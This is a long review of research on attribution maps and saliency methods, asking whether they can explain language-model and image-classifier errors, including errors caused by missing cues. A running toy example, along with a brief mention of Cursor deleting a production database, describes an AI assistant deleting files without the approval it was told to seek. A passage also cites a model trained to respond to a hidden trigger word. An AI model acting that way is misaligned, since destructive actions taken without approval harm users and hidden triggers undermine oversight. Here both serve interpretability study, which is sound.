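Suppose an assistant asks for approval if the prompt contains "Ask before deleting" or "List the files first". It deletes files without asking only when both lines are missing, so both absences are needed to explain the deletion. If the data also include an irrelevant feature, such as the user's time zone, a good map should rank both missing lines above it.

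Schwenke and Atzmueller included irrelevant inputs for this purpose. They counted a failure whenever a needed input scored lower than the highest-scoring irrelevant one. They also measured the share of all relevant inputs that scored below that irrelevant input. The table covers networks that had classified every test case correctly. Both figures are averages over all datasets and give each class equal weight.

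| Method | Cases with a needed input ranked too low (%) | Relevant inputs ranked too low (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 26.4 | 21.5 |
| Guided GradCAM | 27.6 | 22.1 |
| Deconvolution | 31.9 | 25.1 |
| DeepLIFT | 32.2 | 26.1 |
| LRP-Rollout | 34.8 | 29.3 |
| Feature permutation | 35.1 | 27.6 |
| LRP-Transformer | 35.9 | 29.5 |
| KernelSHAP | 45.2 | 35.8 |
| LRP-Full | 46.0 | 39.3 |
| GradCAM | 46.5 | 38.9 |
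| Attention | 48.1 | 42.6 |
| GradCAM++ | 50.4 | 42.3 |
| SHAP-IQ | 51.9 | 35.4 |
| LRP-Transformer CLS | 53.0 | 43.9 |

Even the best method ranked a needed input too low in about a quarter of cases, although the researchers handled negative scores in whichever way gave each method the fewest failures.

The percentages don't measure how often the methods miss absences, because many of the needed inputs were true and the researchers grouped cases by logical structure rather than by presence and absence. One group, for example, combines an AND rule whose inputs are all true with an OR rule whose inputs are all false. Every input is needed in both cases, and many methods had more difficulty here than in cases where a single input would have been enough. So an absence that has its own value can still score too low, just as a present feature can.

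Some of the failures may also reflect the networks rather than the maps. A network can give the right class every time while an irrelevant input slightly changes its numerical output. A method that gives that input a score for this small effect describes the network accurately, even though the logical rule doesn't include the input. Schwenke and Atzmueller acknowledge the problem but argue that a useful explanation should still rank the relevant inputs highest.

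### From built-in causes to natural errors

Planting a cause doesn't guarantee that a network uses it. Adebayo and colleagues trained a network on images of birds against the sky and dogs against bamboo. Because it could classify the backgrounds alone, they concluded that a correct map should highlight the background. Zhou and colleagues trained a network on the same data and found that it could also classify the animals alone, so a map that highlighted the dog might have been right. Random labels solve this problem, but only by making the birds irrelevant to the task, and few real tasks are like that.

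Performance on hand-built networks may not represent performance in practice either, as Lee and colleagues caution. In their tests, gradient times input had an error of 11.9 on the hand-built networks and less than 1 on the trained ones.

The experiments are still good evidence against the assumption that a map shows everything an output depended on, because the green pixel test is a clear counterexample, and one is enough. We can't use them to estimate how often a missing cue causes a natural error, because the researchers decided how often the cue would be missing. Also, most of the outputs in the motion and pixel tests were correct. For example, the network correctly classified images as having no green pixel, but the map was misleading about why.

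These researchers also had a list of possible causes, which people don't have for a natural error. Zhou and colleagues note that someone who already knows about an artefact can compare the model's predictions with and without it. People turn to maps because they can't anticipate every artefact, and they can't anticipate every line that a prompt might lack either.

The test closest to the log files example is by Lee and colleagues, who trained a small Llama language model to give a fixed one-character reply whenever the prompt contained the word "Bumfuzzle", then checked how much of the attribution went to that word. In the version trained most strongly to respond to the trigger, removing words one at a time scored a perfect 1.00, while integrated gradients scored 0.04. All of the test prompts contained the trigger, so the experiment did not test for a missing cue. To do that, researchers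 could train a model to ask for approval whenever a certain line is present, remove the line, and examine which of the remaining words the map highlights when the model acts without asking.

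## What do maps show when a language model makes a real error?

The researchers who tested maps with watermarks and green pixels had planted the cause themselves. Tan and colleagues instead collected 926 errors that language models made on four standard tests and checked how often attribution could explain them. Nobody knew the causes of these errors in advance, so the results depend on how people read the maps.

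### From a failed answer to a single token

Of the four tests, IFEval contains instructions that a program can check, such as a ban on commas. GAIA2 puts an agent in a simulated environment with apps for messages, shopping and a calendar. MATH consists of maths problems, and EvalPlus consists of tasks that require writing a short program. The models were small. The GAIA2 experiments used a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters, and the others mostly used one with 0.6 billion.

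A map explains one token at a time, so Tan and colleagues looked for the first token at which each answer went wrong. Four large language models each proposed a token independently, and people checked the cases where at least two agreed. On IFEval, MATH and EvalPlus, at least two models chose the same token in 56 to 74 per cent of cases, and tokens within three positions of each other in 87 to 89 per cent.

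They then needed a right token to compare with the wrong one. They searched the model's ten highest-ranked tokens at that point, then a larger model's top ten, and chose a token by hand if neither list had a suitable one. An answer continuing from the replacement had to return to a correct course. They also required the wrong token's logit to exceed the right token's by more than 1, which makes the wrong token at least 2.7 times as likely. For each pair that met both conditions, they applied AttnLRP to the difference between the two logits.

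| Benchmark | Failures | Average input, in tokens | Failures with a usable pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 265 | 54 | 20.8% |
| GAIA2 | 300 | 12,374 | 17.0% |
| MATH | 91 | 116 | 40.7% |
| EvalPlus | 270 | 169 | 19.6% |

These shares come to about 196 usable cases, or 21 per cent of the failures.

### What the maps showed

Two annotators sorted the usable cases by whether the map showed a recognisable pattern. If it didn't, they looked at a graph of the model's internal states, and if that didn't help either, they counted the error as unexplained. On IFEval, GAIA2 and EvalPlus, the map alone was enough in most cases. Many MATH errors stayed unexplained even with the graph. In one, the model had written that 1.0175 to the power of 20 is about 1.4 and continued with a 0 where the next digit should have been 1, an error that no word in the problem seems to explain.

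The appendices give some exact counts for smaller samples. In a first round of labelling, the map or the graph explained 18 of 21 cases from IFEval, 12 of 19 from EvalPlus and 5 of 16 from MATH. In a separate analysis of 57 cases from the same three benchmarks, the map alone was enough in 34 (60 per cent). The paper describes these 57 as all the usable cases from those benchmarks, but the shares in the table imply about 145, so they may be only a first batch.

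When the annotators could explain an error, they labelled it as too little weight on a relevant word, too much weight on an irrelevant one, or both. Too little weight was the most common pattern on all four benchmarks. In a sample of 20 IFEval cases, 14 showed only too little weight, five showed both, and one showed only too much.

These labels are fairly subjective. In the first round, the two annotators gave the same pattern label to only 39 per cent of the IFEval cases. Random choice among three labels would produce agreement about a third of the time. After the annotators discussed the definitions, agreement reached 83 per cent, but this figure comes from 24 EvalPlus cases. Outsiders can't easily check the labels because the study's code, Microsoft's *Debug-XAI*, doesn't include the prompts or the models' answers.

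### Commas, brackets and a loop

The study's main example of too little weight is the itinerary in Shakespearean style, where "commas" was blue on the larger model's map but not on the small one's. In an appendix comparing attribution methods on the same error, however, AttnLRP gave more importance to "not allowed" and "commas" than the plain gradient did, which favoured "Japan" and "Shakespearean". These descriptions can both be true, since a word can score higher with one method than with another and still not score enough to prevent the error, but the reader then has to decide what score would have been enough.

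An EvalPlus case shows the opposite pattern. The prompt asks for a Python function that returns the even digits between a and b, and one of its examples has 8 as the first number and 2 as the second. The small model began its loop with "range(a" instead of "range(min", so the loop finds nothing when a is the larger number. The token "(a" from the first line of the function scored high on the small model's map and much lower on the map of an 8-billion-parameter model. Tan and colleagues therefore classify the error as too much weight on an irrelevant token. One could also say that the model gave too little weight to the example with 8 and 2, or that the prompt lacked the sentence "a may be larger than b". All three descriptions fit the error, but the map cannot show the third because it only scores tokens that are present.

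In a third case the map was little help. An IFEval prompt asks for two names for a new tonic, each in double angle brackets, and tells the model to repeat the request word for word before it answers. The small model repeated the request correctly, but then wrote "First", the next word in the prompt, instead of opening the brackets for the first name. The map had strong colours on both sides, with "First" supporting the error and "brackets" and the bracket symbol opposing it. It didn't show why the logit for "First" was 5.25 higher than the logit for the bracket, which made "First" about 190 times as likely.

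An attribution graph for this case shows how relevance passes from layer to layer between the model's internal states. At layer 16, the relevance of the bracket symbol jumped from 6.72 to 14.0 and overtook that of "First". After that, "First" made large contributions at layers 18, 20 and 23, and the bracket symbol did so at layers 22 and 24, but "First" ended up ahead.

The graph is more detailed than the map, but it still describes only how the words that were present competed. The model was told to repeat "the request above" and may have kept copying because nothing marked where the request ended. If so, the error came from a missing cue, and a line such as "Stop before the word First" would have prevented it. Nobody tested this explanation, and neither the map nor the graph could have suggested it.

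The special marker that opens a text, which the user didn't write, often receives a disproportionate share of the relevance, so the researchers greyed out such markers on their maps. In one MATH case, most of the relevance in the graph went to this marker and to biases inside the model, and very little went to the reasoning steps in the input. The researchers conclude that the model was predisposed to the wrong token. An error might look similar when the input lacks a relevant instruction, because the model has to fall back on some default.

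### Larger models and later training

If the small model gave too little weight to the ban on commas, a model that obeys the ban should give it more. Tan and colleagues ran two larger Qwen3 models on the small model's IFEval failures, and in most cases both ranked the right token above the wrong one. They then divided each prompt into the instruction (such as the ban), the rest of the request, and the answer so far. On average, the instruction's score was not negative in the small model, so the instruction did nothing to discourage the error, but it was clearly negative in the larger models. When a larger model still made the error, its scores were close to the small model's.

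Part of this result follows from the method. AttnLRP scores roughly add up to the difference between the logits, so when a model switches to the right token, the total has to move in the negative direction. The instruction's part in the shift is the informative finding. But in the corrected cases the scores of the other two parts also became negative, so the change wasn't specific to the neglected words. Also, the cases were ones the smallest model had got wrong, so almost any other model would do better on some of them.

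The same caution applies to a comparison across training, which followed errors that Olmo-3-7B-Think made early in its fine-tuning through 12 later versions of the model. The preference for the wrong token declined steadily, and the scores changed most between steps 1,000 and 2,000. That change came mainly from the request and the answer so far, while the scores of the instructions changed more gradually.

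### An ignored cue and a missing cue

The toy model shows how neglect differs from absence. Suppose the user did write "Ask before deleting", but the assistant gives the line very little weight:

> E = 2a + b − 0.5c

With all three phrases present, E is 2.5, so the assistant deletes the files without asking. The scores are 2, 1 and −0.5. Without the line that scores −0.5, E is 3 and the scores are 2 and 1. The assistant makes the same error in both cases, and the two maps look the same except for one faintly coloured line.

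The line "Ask before deleting" is an ignored cue in the first prompt and a missing cue in the second. An ignored cue is in the input, so a map can score it, but a score of −0.5 doesn't by itself show that the assistant neglected the line. "You maintain this server" could have the same score, and that wouldn't be an error. A reader can infer neglect only if they expect the line to matter more, either from reading the prompt or because a stronger model gives it a score of −4. If the assistant ignored the line completely, the line would score 0, just like the filler words around it.

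A missing cue has no such number to compare. The user could still run a stronger model on the original prompt. If it asked for approval without being told to, that would show that the stronger model didn't need the line, but its map would cover the same 18 words.

A map without any blue words can appear both when the model ignored a rule and when nobody wrote one, so the reader has to check the prompt to tell these errors apart. This is quick in a prompt of four sentences, but in a GAIA2 input of 12,000 tokens, a relevant rule could be anywhere. The repair depends on which error occurred. If the rule is already in the prompt, advice to add it helps little, and the user may have to move or reword the rule, or change the model. Cursor's deletion of a production database may be a case where the rule was already in the prompt.

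### Do the usable pairs favour errors that a map can explain?

The researchers excluded most failures before making a map. On IFEval and GAIA2, they excluded about two thirds because no replacement token would correct the answer. On EvalPlus, they excluded 43 per cent at an earlier step because they couldn't identify a first wrong token. The remaining errors have a clear turning point and a single token that fixes them, which contrastive attribution needs. This selection leaves out most errors that build up over several steps and most of those where the model couldn't have finished the task from any starting point.

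Errors of omission are also hard to fit into this design. If a travel assistant never reminds the user about a visa, every word of its answer may be fine, and the only token that could count as wrong is the one that ends the answer. A missing cue often leads to omissions like this.

MATH had the highest share of usable pairs, about twice that of the other benchmarks, but the lowest share of explained errors, so the filter doesn't simply select errors that are easy to explain. It can also keep errors that involve missing cues. The log files example would probably pass, since replacing the first token of the delete command with the first token of a question should be enough to make the assistant ask.

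The choice of benchmarks probably matters more. A test that a program can mark usually has to state its requirements. When a model breaks a rule in IFEval, the rule is in the prompt, so the prompt nearly always contains a relevant word that the model could have given more weight. GAIA2 includes tasks that test how an agent deals with ambiguity, and these come closest to the log files, but the study doesn't report them separately. The annotators also had no label for a missing cue, so they would have had to label such a case as too much weight on some other word or leave it unexplained. The finding that too little weight was the most common pattern therefore applies to prompts that state their requirements, which everyday prompts often don't.

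On the study's project page, Tan and colleagues write that attribution reveals meaningful patterns in the majority of cases, which refers to the usable cases. If the 57 cases in the appendix are typical, a map alone explains about 60 per cent of the 21 per cent that were usable, or roughly one in eight of all failures. The figure could be higher, because some of the discarded failures might have had informative maps under looser rules. To test whether the choice of correct token matters, the researchers tried three alternatives for each of 12 cases, and on average 7.5 of the ten words that most favoured the error stayed the same. That is reassuring about the usable cases, but the test included only cases with an accepted pair, so it provides little evidence about the rest.

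### Masking two words

Tan and colleagues also tested whether the highest-scoring tokens caused the errors. For 60 failures from all four benchmarks, they masked the top-ranked tokens until the wrong token was no longer the model's top prediction. This took an average of 1.7 tokens with AttnLRP, which worked every time, and 3.7 with the plain gradient, which failed in 3.3 per cent of cases. They suggest that developers could use maps this way to find which parts of a prompt to rewrite.

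The comparison is good evidence that AttnLRP ranks influential words better than the gradient does, but weaker evidence about what causes the errors. A case counted as fixed when the wrong token lost first place, even if the right one didn't replace it. The paper also reports no comparison with masking random words, which could flip some predictions too, especially in a 54-token prompt where two words may contain much of the task. Flipping a prediction by masking two tokens would be much stronger evidence in a GAIA2 input, but the paper doesn't break down the results by benchmark.

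As with removing "Delete" from the log files prompt, a flipped prediction doesn't show that the masked words had too much influence. In the study's most common pattern, the model gave too little weight to a relevant word. Masking other words doesn't correct that and only weakens the support for the wrong prediction. Masking flipped all 60 predictions, so the result can't distinguish errors where a word had too much influence from errors where a word had too little, or where a necessary word was missing from the input.

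### When one example settles the rule

To find out whether a low score means that a model neglected part of the prompt, we need cases where we know which part should have decided the answer. Ye, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2025) built such cases from prompts with worked examples in *Can Input Attributions Explain Inductive Reasoning in In-Context Learning?* In one task, "aa" becomes "aaaa" and "hh" becomes "hhhh", so the rule could be to add two letters or to double their number. One more example, in which "vvv" becomes "vvvvv", shows that the rule is to add two. The model then has to complete "i". The correct answer is "iii", while doubling would give "ii".

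They wrote five tasks of this kind, plus a simple one in which the model looks up a value given earlier in the prompt. Each task had 360 questions, with 10, 50 or 100 examples in the prompt, exactly one of which determined the correct answer. They trained six models, with 2 to 27 billion parameters, to do the tasks well. They then added up the scores of the words in each example and checked whether the deciding example scored highest, or in the top two, since a model also needs one other example to compare it with. With 10 examples, guessing would pass the first test 10 per cent of the time and the second 20 per cent. For most methods, they explained the correct answer in contrast to the answer that the other rule would give.

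Removing one example at a time generally worked best, as expected, because the task needed the deciding example. Among the gradient methods, the plain gradient did best in most tasks, and integrated gradients did worst in all six. No method worked well on three tasks that used short sentences, such as one where the answer depended on either the verb or the object. The gradient methods tended to do worse on larger models but did not get much worse as the number of examples grew.

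Even the removal method often missed the deciding example. Ye and colleagues found a likely reason when they tested Gemma-2-2B without that example in the prompt. The table shows how often the model then answered correctly, depending on which rule was correct, and how often the removal method had ranked the deciding example first.

| Task: rule A or rule B | Correct without the example, rule A (%) | Correct without the example, rule B (%) | Removal ranks the example first (%) |
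|---|---|---|---|
| Letter by position, or the odd one out | 98.0 | 0.5 | 56.0 |
| Add letters, or multiply them | 34.5 | 65.5 | 92.2 |
| Verb, or object | 100.0 | 0.0 | 50.3 |
| Verb ends in "-ing", or sentence starts with "The" | 98.0 | 2.0 | 50.0 |
| Contains an adjective, or is in title case | 68.5 | 31.5 | 51.1 |

In the verb or object task, the model always used the verb rule (rule A) unless an example indicated otherwise. That rule was correct in half of the questions, so removing the deciding example from those questions did not change the answer. The removal method found the example about half the time, which fits this explanation well. The last row fits less well, because the model's preference was weaker there but the method did no better.

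The table also shows what happens when a cue is missing, although the researchers had a different purpose. When the object rule is correct, the model is wrong every time without the deciding example and nearly always right with it. The other examples fit both rules equally, so the preference for the verb comes from the model rather than from them. Ye and colleagues computed no maps for wrong answers, but any such map would have had to assign its scores to examples that don't distinguish the rules. Similarly, if an assistant deletes files by default unless told to ask, the words "Delete the old log files" may only trigger that default.

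These results also make a low score weaker evidence that the model ignored part of its input. The models in this study answered correctly, often because of the deciding example, yet several methods ranked that example low. So if "commas" is faint on the map of a failed itinerary, the model may have ignored the word, or the method may have missed its influence. AttnLRP wasn't among the methods tested, so it may do better. The tasks are also artificial, and the models date from 2023 and 2024.

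In another test, closer to how people use language models now, Ye and colleagues had a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model write out its reasoning before answering the task about adding or multiplying. The removal method then assigned 82 per cent of the attribution to the model's own reasoning and ranked the deciding example first in only 11 per cent of cases, about the same as guessing. The other methods assigned between 23 and 43 per cent to the reasoning and ranked the example first in 9 to 15 per cent of cases. If an assistant wrote a plan before deleting the log files, a map of the deletion could place much of the attribution on the plan. The user would then need another map to see which words of the prompt had led to the plan.

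## How reliable is a map about the words that are present?

When the user with the log files finds no word on a map that could explain the error, this suggests a missing cue only if the method usually highlights causes that are in the prompt. In an invented example, 100 errors have a cause in the prompt and 100 have a missing cue, and 60 of the maps for missing cues have no clear highlight. If the method highlights 90 of the 100 present causes, another 10 maps have no clear highlight, so 60 of these 70 maps (86 per cent) belong to errors with a missing cue. If it highlights only 50 present causes, the share is 60 of 110 (55 per cent), and the user has learned almost nothing from the map, because 50 per cent of all the errors had a missing cue.

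### A theorem about SHAP and integrated gradients

A 2021 *Nature* study of cancer drug trials used Shapley values to examine the trials' eligibility rules. It concluded that rules with values close to zero had no effect on its measure of survival. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, quote this conclusion as an example of how people commonly read attribution scores, and prove that such readings are unsafe in general.

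Their theorem concerns how the output changes when one feature changes and the others stay the same. For example, a bank's customer might ask whether a higher income would improve the chance of a loan, and a doctor might ask whether a watermark on an X-ray affects the diagnosis. The theorem applies to every attribution method that is complete and linear, including integrated gradients and SHAP. Linearity means that if a model just adds up a separate function of each feature, the method gives each feature the score it would get if its function were the whole model.

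A model with one feature is enough to show the problem. Suppose an assistant computes an error score from the urgency of a request, which is 2 for this input and 0 at the baseline. Completeness then requires the attribution to equal the error score at 2 minus the error score at 0. The table shows four possible models, whose error scores follow straight lines between the given values.

| Model | Error score at urgency 0, 1, 2, 3 | Attribution at urgency 2 | Effect of slightly more urgency |
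|---|---|---|---|
| Rising | 0, 1, 2, 3 | 2 | Raises the error score |
| Flat | 0, 2, 2, 2 | 2 | None |
| Falling | 0, 3, 2, 1 | 2 | Lowers the error score |
| Peaked | 0, 2, 0, −2 | 0 | Lowers the error score |

Urgency gets the same attribution in the rising, flat and falling models, although a small increase in urgency affects each model's output differently. In the peaked model its attribution is 0, yet a small change in urgency has a larger effect than in any of the others. The attribution depends on the total change in output from the baseline, while the effect of a small change depends on the slope at the input, and a flexible model can combine any total with any slope. The same examples work for inputs with many features because of linearity, which makes the attribution of urgency depend only on its own function in a model that adds up a separate function for each feature.

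The proof requires that the feature can take a range of values around its current one, and that the baseline lies at least partly outside the range the user asks about. It also requires that the set of possible models includes functions that behave in any chosen way near the input and follow straight lines further away. Ordinary ReLU networks meet this last requirement if they are large enough.

Bilodeau and colleagues state the result in terms of statistical testing. A user starts from a hypothesis, such as "the output doesn't depend on this feature", and uses the attribution to decide whether to reject it. Specificity is the probability of correctly keeping the hypothesis and sensitivity is the probability of correctly rejecting it, each for the model on which the user does worst. Whatever rule the user follows:

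> specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Someone who ignores the map and tosses a coin has a specificity and a sensitivity of 0.5, which already reaches this limit.

The theorem is about the worst case, so maps could still work well on the models that training usually produces. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also calculated an average for a very simple family of models, f(x) = axⁿ − x, where a is drawn at random. For the input x = 1 and a suitable baseline, the attribution and the slope had opposite signs between 25 and 50 per cent of the time.

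The theorem also fits prompts less well than loan applications, because a word is either in the prompt or not. The theorem covers features that vary continuously, and Bilodeau and colleagues expect it to extend to features with more than a few possible values. A similar mismatch can still occur when words interact. In the earlier toy model E = 2a + b − 4ac, "Delete" has a Shapley value of 0 when all three phrases are present, but removing it changes E from −1 to 1.

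### What simpler methods can still do

The theorem doesn't cover the plain gradient, which is not complete. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a position paper on false discoveries, is therefore too broad when it summarises these results as showing that no attribution method meets intuitive requirements across broad classes of models. In the table above, the gradients at urgency 2 are 1, 0, −1 and −2, which are correct for all four models. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient can always show whether a model is sensitive to a small enough change in a feature. It can fail for larger changes, as it does in the flat model because of saturation.

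They then tested five methods on real data, using five tabular datasets and three image datasets. For each dataset, they trained 10 networks and chose 20 test inputs. They used the attributions to predict whether increasing a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to that feature. To find the right answers, they moved the feature up and down by as much as 10 per cent of its range and recorded the output.

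SHAP and integrated gradients did little better than guessing in almost every test. Plain gradients, LIME and SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over slightly altered copies of the input) did much better on some of the tables. On images, all five methods were close to guessing. The image result has limited bearing on how people use maps, because the features were single pixels and few people read a saliency map to find out what one pixel does. A method could fail this test and still highlight the right region.

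For anyone who needs a dependable answer, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend changing the feature and running the model again. They give a formula for the chance of detecting that a model is sensitive to a feature after n random changes:

> chance of detection = 1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

Here ε is the smallest effect that matters, δ is the largest change to the feature, and L is a limit on how fast the output can change. With ε = 0.01, δ = 0.05 and L = 1, five runs give a 92 per cent chance. But the number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features that may act together, and ten features need about 20,000 runs for a chance above 90 per cent.

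### Maps of networks that have learned nothing

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Julius Adebayo and colleagues replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers and drew the map again. The randomized network has learned nothing, so if the map stays the same, it can't be showing what the trained network learned. They also trained networks on shuffled labels. Williamson, Ji and Dwyer report in *CASE* (2025) that the maps from some methods did not change in these tests.

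Others questioned how much the check proves. Yona and Greenfeld argued in 2021 that some of the results came from the tasks rather than the methods. If every photograph has one object against a plain background, maps of very different networks may all trace its outline. In 2023 Binder and colleagues pointed out that when only the later layers are random, strong activations from the earlier layers still get through, so even a good method should give a partly similar map. They also found that uninformative maps could easily pass, since random scores change whenever the network does. So although failing the check is a warning sign, passing it is weak evidence that a map is right.

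*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends random networks as a standard control for all kinds of explanation. Its title comes from a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The usual analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures, because it ran many comparisons without correcting for chance. In the log files example, the control would be a map from a copy of the assistant with random weights. If "Delete" were just as dark on that map, its colour on the original map would be no evidence about what the assistant had learned.

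A map can also respond to a model's weights and still fail to show an unwanted pattern in them. In 2022 Adebayo and colleagues trained image classifiers to rely on planted signals and tested whether explanations would reveal a signal to someone who didn't know what to look for. The explanations were ineffective, especially for signals that are hard to see, such as a blurred background. Attribution methods also sometimes suggested that a network relied on a signal in the image when it didn't. A user investigating an error could waste a lot of time on these false alarms.

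### Nearly the same map for two classes

Someone investigating an error usually wants to know why the model chose the wrong answer over the right one. If the maps for both answers look the same, they can't explain the choice. Williamson and colleagues tested this with Grad-CAM and four related methods for image classifiers. Grad-CAM takes the channels of a late layer, weights each by its effect on a chosen class's score, adds them up, and enlarges the result to the size of the photograph.

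For each photograph, the researchers drew one map for the class the network ranked first and one for the class it ranked second. They measured how much the top 5 per cent of pixels in the two maps overlapped. A method passed on a network if a statistical test showed that the median overlap was below half. They tested five methods on four networks trained on ImageNet, and 10 of the 20 combinations failed. Grad-CAM passed only on DenseNet. When the researchers used a different late layer of that network, Grad-CAM and three of the other four methods failed.

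Maps for two classes could be nearly identical and both be accurate. If the classes are similar breeds of dog, for example, both scores may depend on the same ears and fur. The study also used only photographs that the networks had classified correctly. Still, the result is a good reason not to read a map for one class as an explanation of why the model preferred that class to another.

Williamson and colleagues' method, CASE, removes what the classes have in common. It finds the three classes that the network most often confuses with the chosen one, averages their gradients, and subtracts the part of the chosen class's gradient that lies along that average. If the chosen class's gradient is (3, 1) and the average is (2, 0), then (0, 1) remains. CASE passed the test on all four networks. It is similar to contrastive attribution.

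A class-specific map can be worse at finding the pixels that support a prediction most strongly, though, because those aren't always the pixels that distinguish two classes. When the researchers blanked out the highest-scoring 5 per cent of pixels in photographs given to VGG-19, the network's confidence fell by 13.2 percentage points with CASE and 15.4 with LayerCAM, an older method. On ResNet-50 there was no significant difference between the methods.

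### When removal distorts the output

LIME, SHAP and occlusion all rely on the model's response to incomplete inputs. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* gives an example of how this can go wrong. A network correctly detected a tumour in a brain scan, and still detected it when it was given only some of the relevant areas. When the researchers blacked out irrelevant areas instead, the network's prediction changed to "healthy", although the tumour was still visible.

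The paper measures this distortion by comparing how often the model predicts each class on intact and on blanked-out inputs:

> bias = Σ qₖ × ln(qₖ / pₖ)

Here pₖ is the share of intact inputs that the model assigns to class k, and qₖ is the same share for blanked-out inputs. If the model classifies half of the intact scans as healthy but 80 per cent of the blanked-out ones, the bias is 0.8 × ln 1.6 + 0.2 × ln 0.4, or about 0.19. If blanking doesn't change the shares, the bias is 0.

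If blacking out any patch makes the model more likely to predict "healthy", a removal method may make irrelevant patches appear to support the tumour diagnosis.

The proposed correction, MCal, leaves the model unchanged and adjusts its logits with a linear formula. The researchers fit this formula so that the prediction on a blanked-out input matches the prediction on the intact one. MCal reduced the bias on medical images, exam questions and tables, often at least as much as retraining the model did. On the brain scans, it also helped LIME and SHAP perform better on a test of whether the highest-scoring areas alone preserve the prediction.

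The correction takes little compute, but the evidence for it is partly circular. MCal is trained to keep predictions the same when parts of the input are missing, and the test scores it on the same property. In some of its training inputs, the blanked-out part was the real evidence. If the tumour is hidden, "healthy" may be a reasonable answer, and a correction that restores "tumour" would hide a real effect. The skew towards "healthy" persisted when the researchers avoided blanking out the patches most likely to contain the tumour, so at least some of it was a true distortion.

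### A password in a long text

To test language models on long inputs, Zhang, Wang and colleagues, in *The Fragile Truth of Saliency* (2025), hid one useful sentence, 'The password to get into the zone of Hagazin is "Yin"', in a lot of irrelevant text, such as an essay about taking earplugs to an island. The prompt ended by asking for the password. Once the model had answered correctly, the researchers computed a map for the answer "Yin". They then measured the hit ratio, which is the share of the total score that went to the system prompt (the general instructions at the start), the useful sentence and the question.

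They tested seven existing methods and their own, attention bias optimisation (ABO). The table shows hit ratios for ABO and six of the existing methods on a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. "Equal scores" gives every token the same score, so its hit ratio is the relevant text's share of the prompt. The last column is each method's hit ratio at 10,000 tokens divided by that share.

| Method | 1,000 tokens (%) | 3,000 tokens (%) | 10,000 tokens (%) | Compared with equal scores at 10,000 |
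|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal scores | 7.2 | 2.4 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| Gradient norm | 10.2 | 3.2 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| Gradient times input | 13.6 | 3.3 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| AtMan (suppresses attention to tokens) | 20.2 | 13.3 | 3.1 | 4.3 |
| TokenSHAP (sampled Shapley values) | 15.5 | 10.3 | 3.7 | 5.2 |
| TDD (based on token distributions) | 13.3 | 9.2 | 4.4 | 6.1 |
| AT2 (a linear model) | 20.4 | 14.4 | 5.6 | 7.8 |
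| ABO | 45.3 | 27.8 | 15.4 | 21.4 |

At 10,000 tokens, every existing method gave more than 94 per cent of the total score to irrelevant text. Zhang and colleagues describe this as a collapse in accuracy. But the relevant text also shrinks from 7.2 to 0.7 per cent of the prompt as prompts get longer, so the same hit ratio would be harder to maintain even with a good method. Relative to a baseline that scores all the text equally, every method did better on the longest prompts than on the shortest. AT2's hit ratio, for example, was 2.8 times the baseline's on the shortest prompts and 7.8 times on the longest.

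The hit ratio doesn't measure whether the darkest words are the right ones, which is what matters to a reader. About 9,900 irrelevant tokens can make up most of the total score even if each is very pale. With AT2, a relevant token in the longest prompts scored on average about eight times as much as an irrelevant one, which might be enough to make the useful sentence stand out. However, the paper's example of an AT2 map, for a prompt of about 1,000 tokens, also has clearly shaded punctuation and common words such as "the" and "of". In a GAIA2 input of 12,000 tokens, a few hundred false highlights like these could hide a relevant rule.

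ABO learns one number for each token and adds it to the attention scores throughout the model. It adjusts these numbers to make the chosen output more likely, with a penalty that keeps most of them small. A token gets a high score if increasing the attention on it makes that output more likely. ABO's maps were more useful than the older ones in the password test, but most of their score still went to irrelevant text, and each map needs a separate optimisation. The test covers only retrieving a fact, and its models date from 2023 to early 2025.

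Another test by Zhang and colleagues is more favourable to the older methods. They removed the lowest-scoring tokens from long documents and asked Qwen3-14B questions about the documents. With half of the tokens gone, the model answered 79.6 per cent of questions correctly when tokens were scored by gradient norm and 81.7 per cent when they were scored by ABO, compared with 45.5 per cent for the equal-scores control. With only 5 per cent of the tokens left, it answered 10.1 per cent correctly with the gradient norm, 51.2 per cent with ABO and 0 per cent with the control. Even the gradient norm, the simplest gradient map, could separate the more useful half of a document from the less useful half, but it was poor at identifying the few tokens that mattered most.

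The researchers also collected 50 maths problems that a model had got wrong by overlooking a word. In one, a quarter of the *remaining* students took jazz dance, but the model calculated a quarter of all the students. Increasing the model's attention to the overlooked words corrected 45 of the 50 answers. This is strong evidence that a word in the problem can cause an error by having too little influence on the answer. But the researchers chose the words by hand, so the experiment doesn't show that a map would have found them.

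### Do maps help anyone predict a model?

An imperfect map could still be useful, so some researchers have tested whether maps help people. In 2020 Shen and Huang showed 150 online workers photographs that a classifier had mislabelled, together with the correct labels, and asked them to guess the wrong label. Workers who also saw saliency maps were roughly 10 per cent less accurate. In the same year, Adebayo and colleagues asked people to judge whether classifiers were fit for use, including some with the bugs described earlier. People failed to identify the faulty models from the maps and relied mainly on the predicted labels. Williamson and colleagues report that HIVE, another study with human participants, found that visual explanations can increase trust even when the model is wrong.

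These studies are about image classifiers, and a coloured word may be easier to interpret than a coloured patch of a photograph. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) studied text and used a language model as the reader. They had three models answer questions about Wikipedia passages. They then gave GPT-5-mini a question, a model's answer and a second question about the same passage, and asked it to predict the model's answer to the second question. They did this for 1,204 pairs of questions, with and without an explanation of the first answer.

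A removal method scored the sentences and words of the passage. A template turned the scores into text explanations, such as "The model mainly relies on the following sentences", followed by the highest-scoring sentence. The table shows how many percentage points each kind of explanation added to the share of answers that GPT-5-mini predicted exactly.

| Explanation | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
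|---|---|---|---|
| Top sentence | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 |
| Top sentence and top word | 8.9 | 8.1 | 8.8 |
| Top word | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.6 |
| The same evidence, rewritten by a language model | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.4 |

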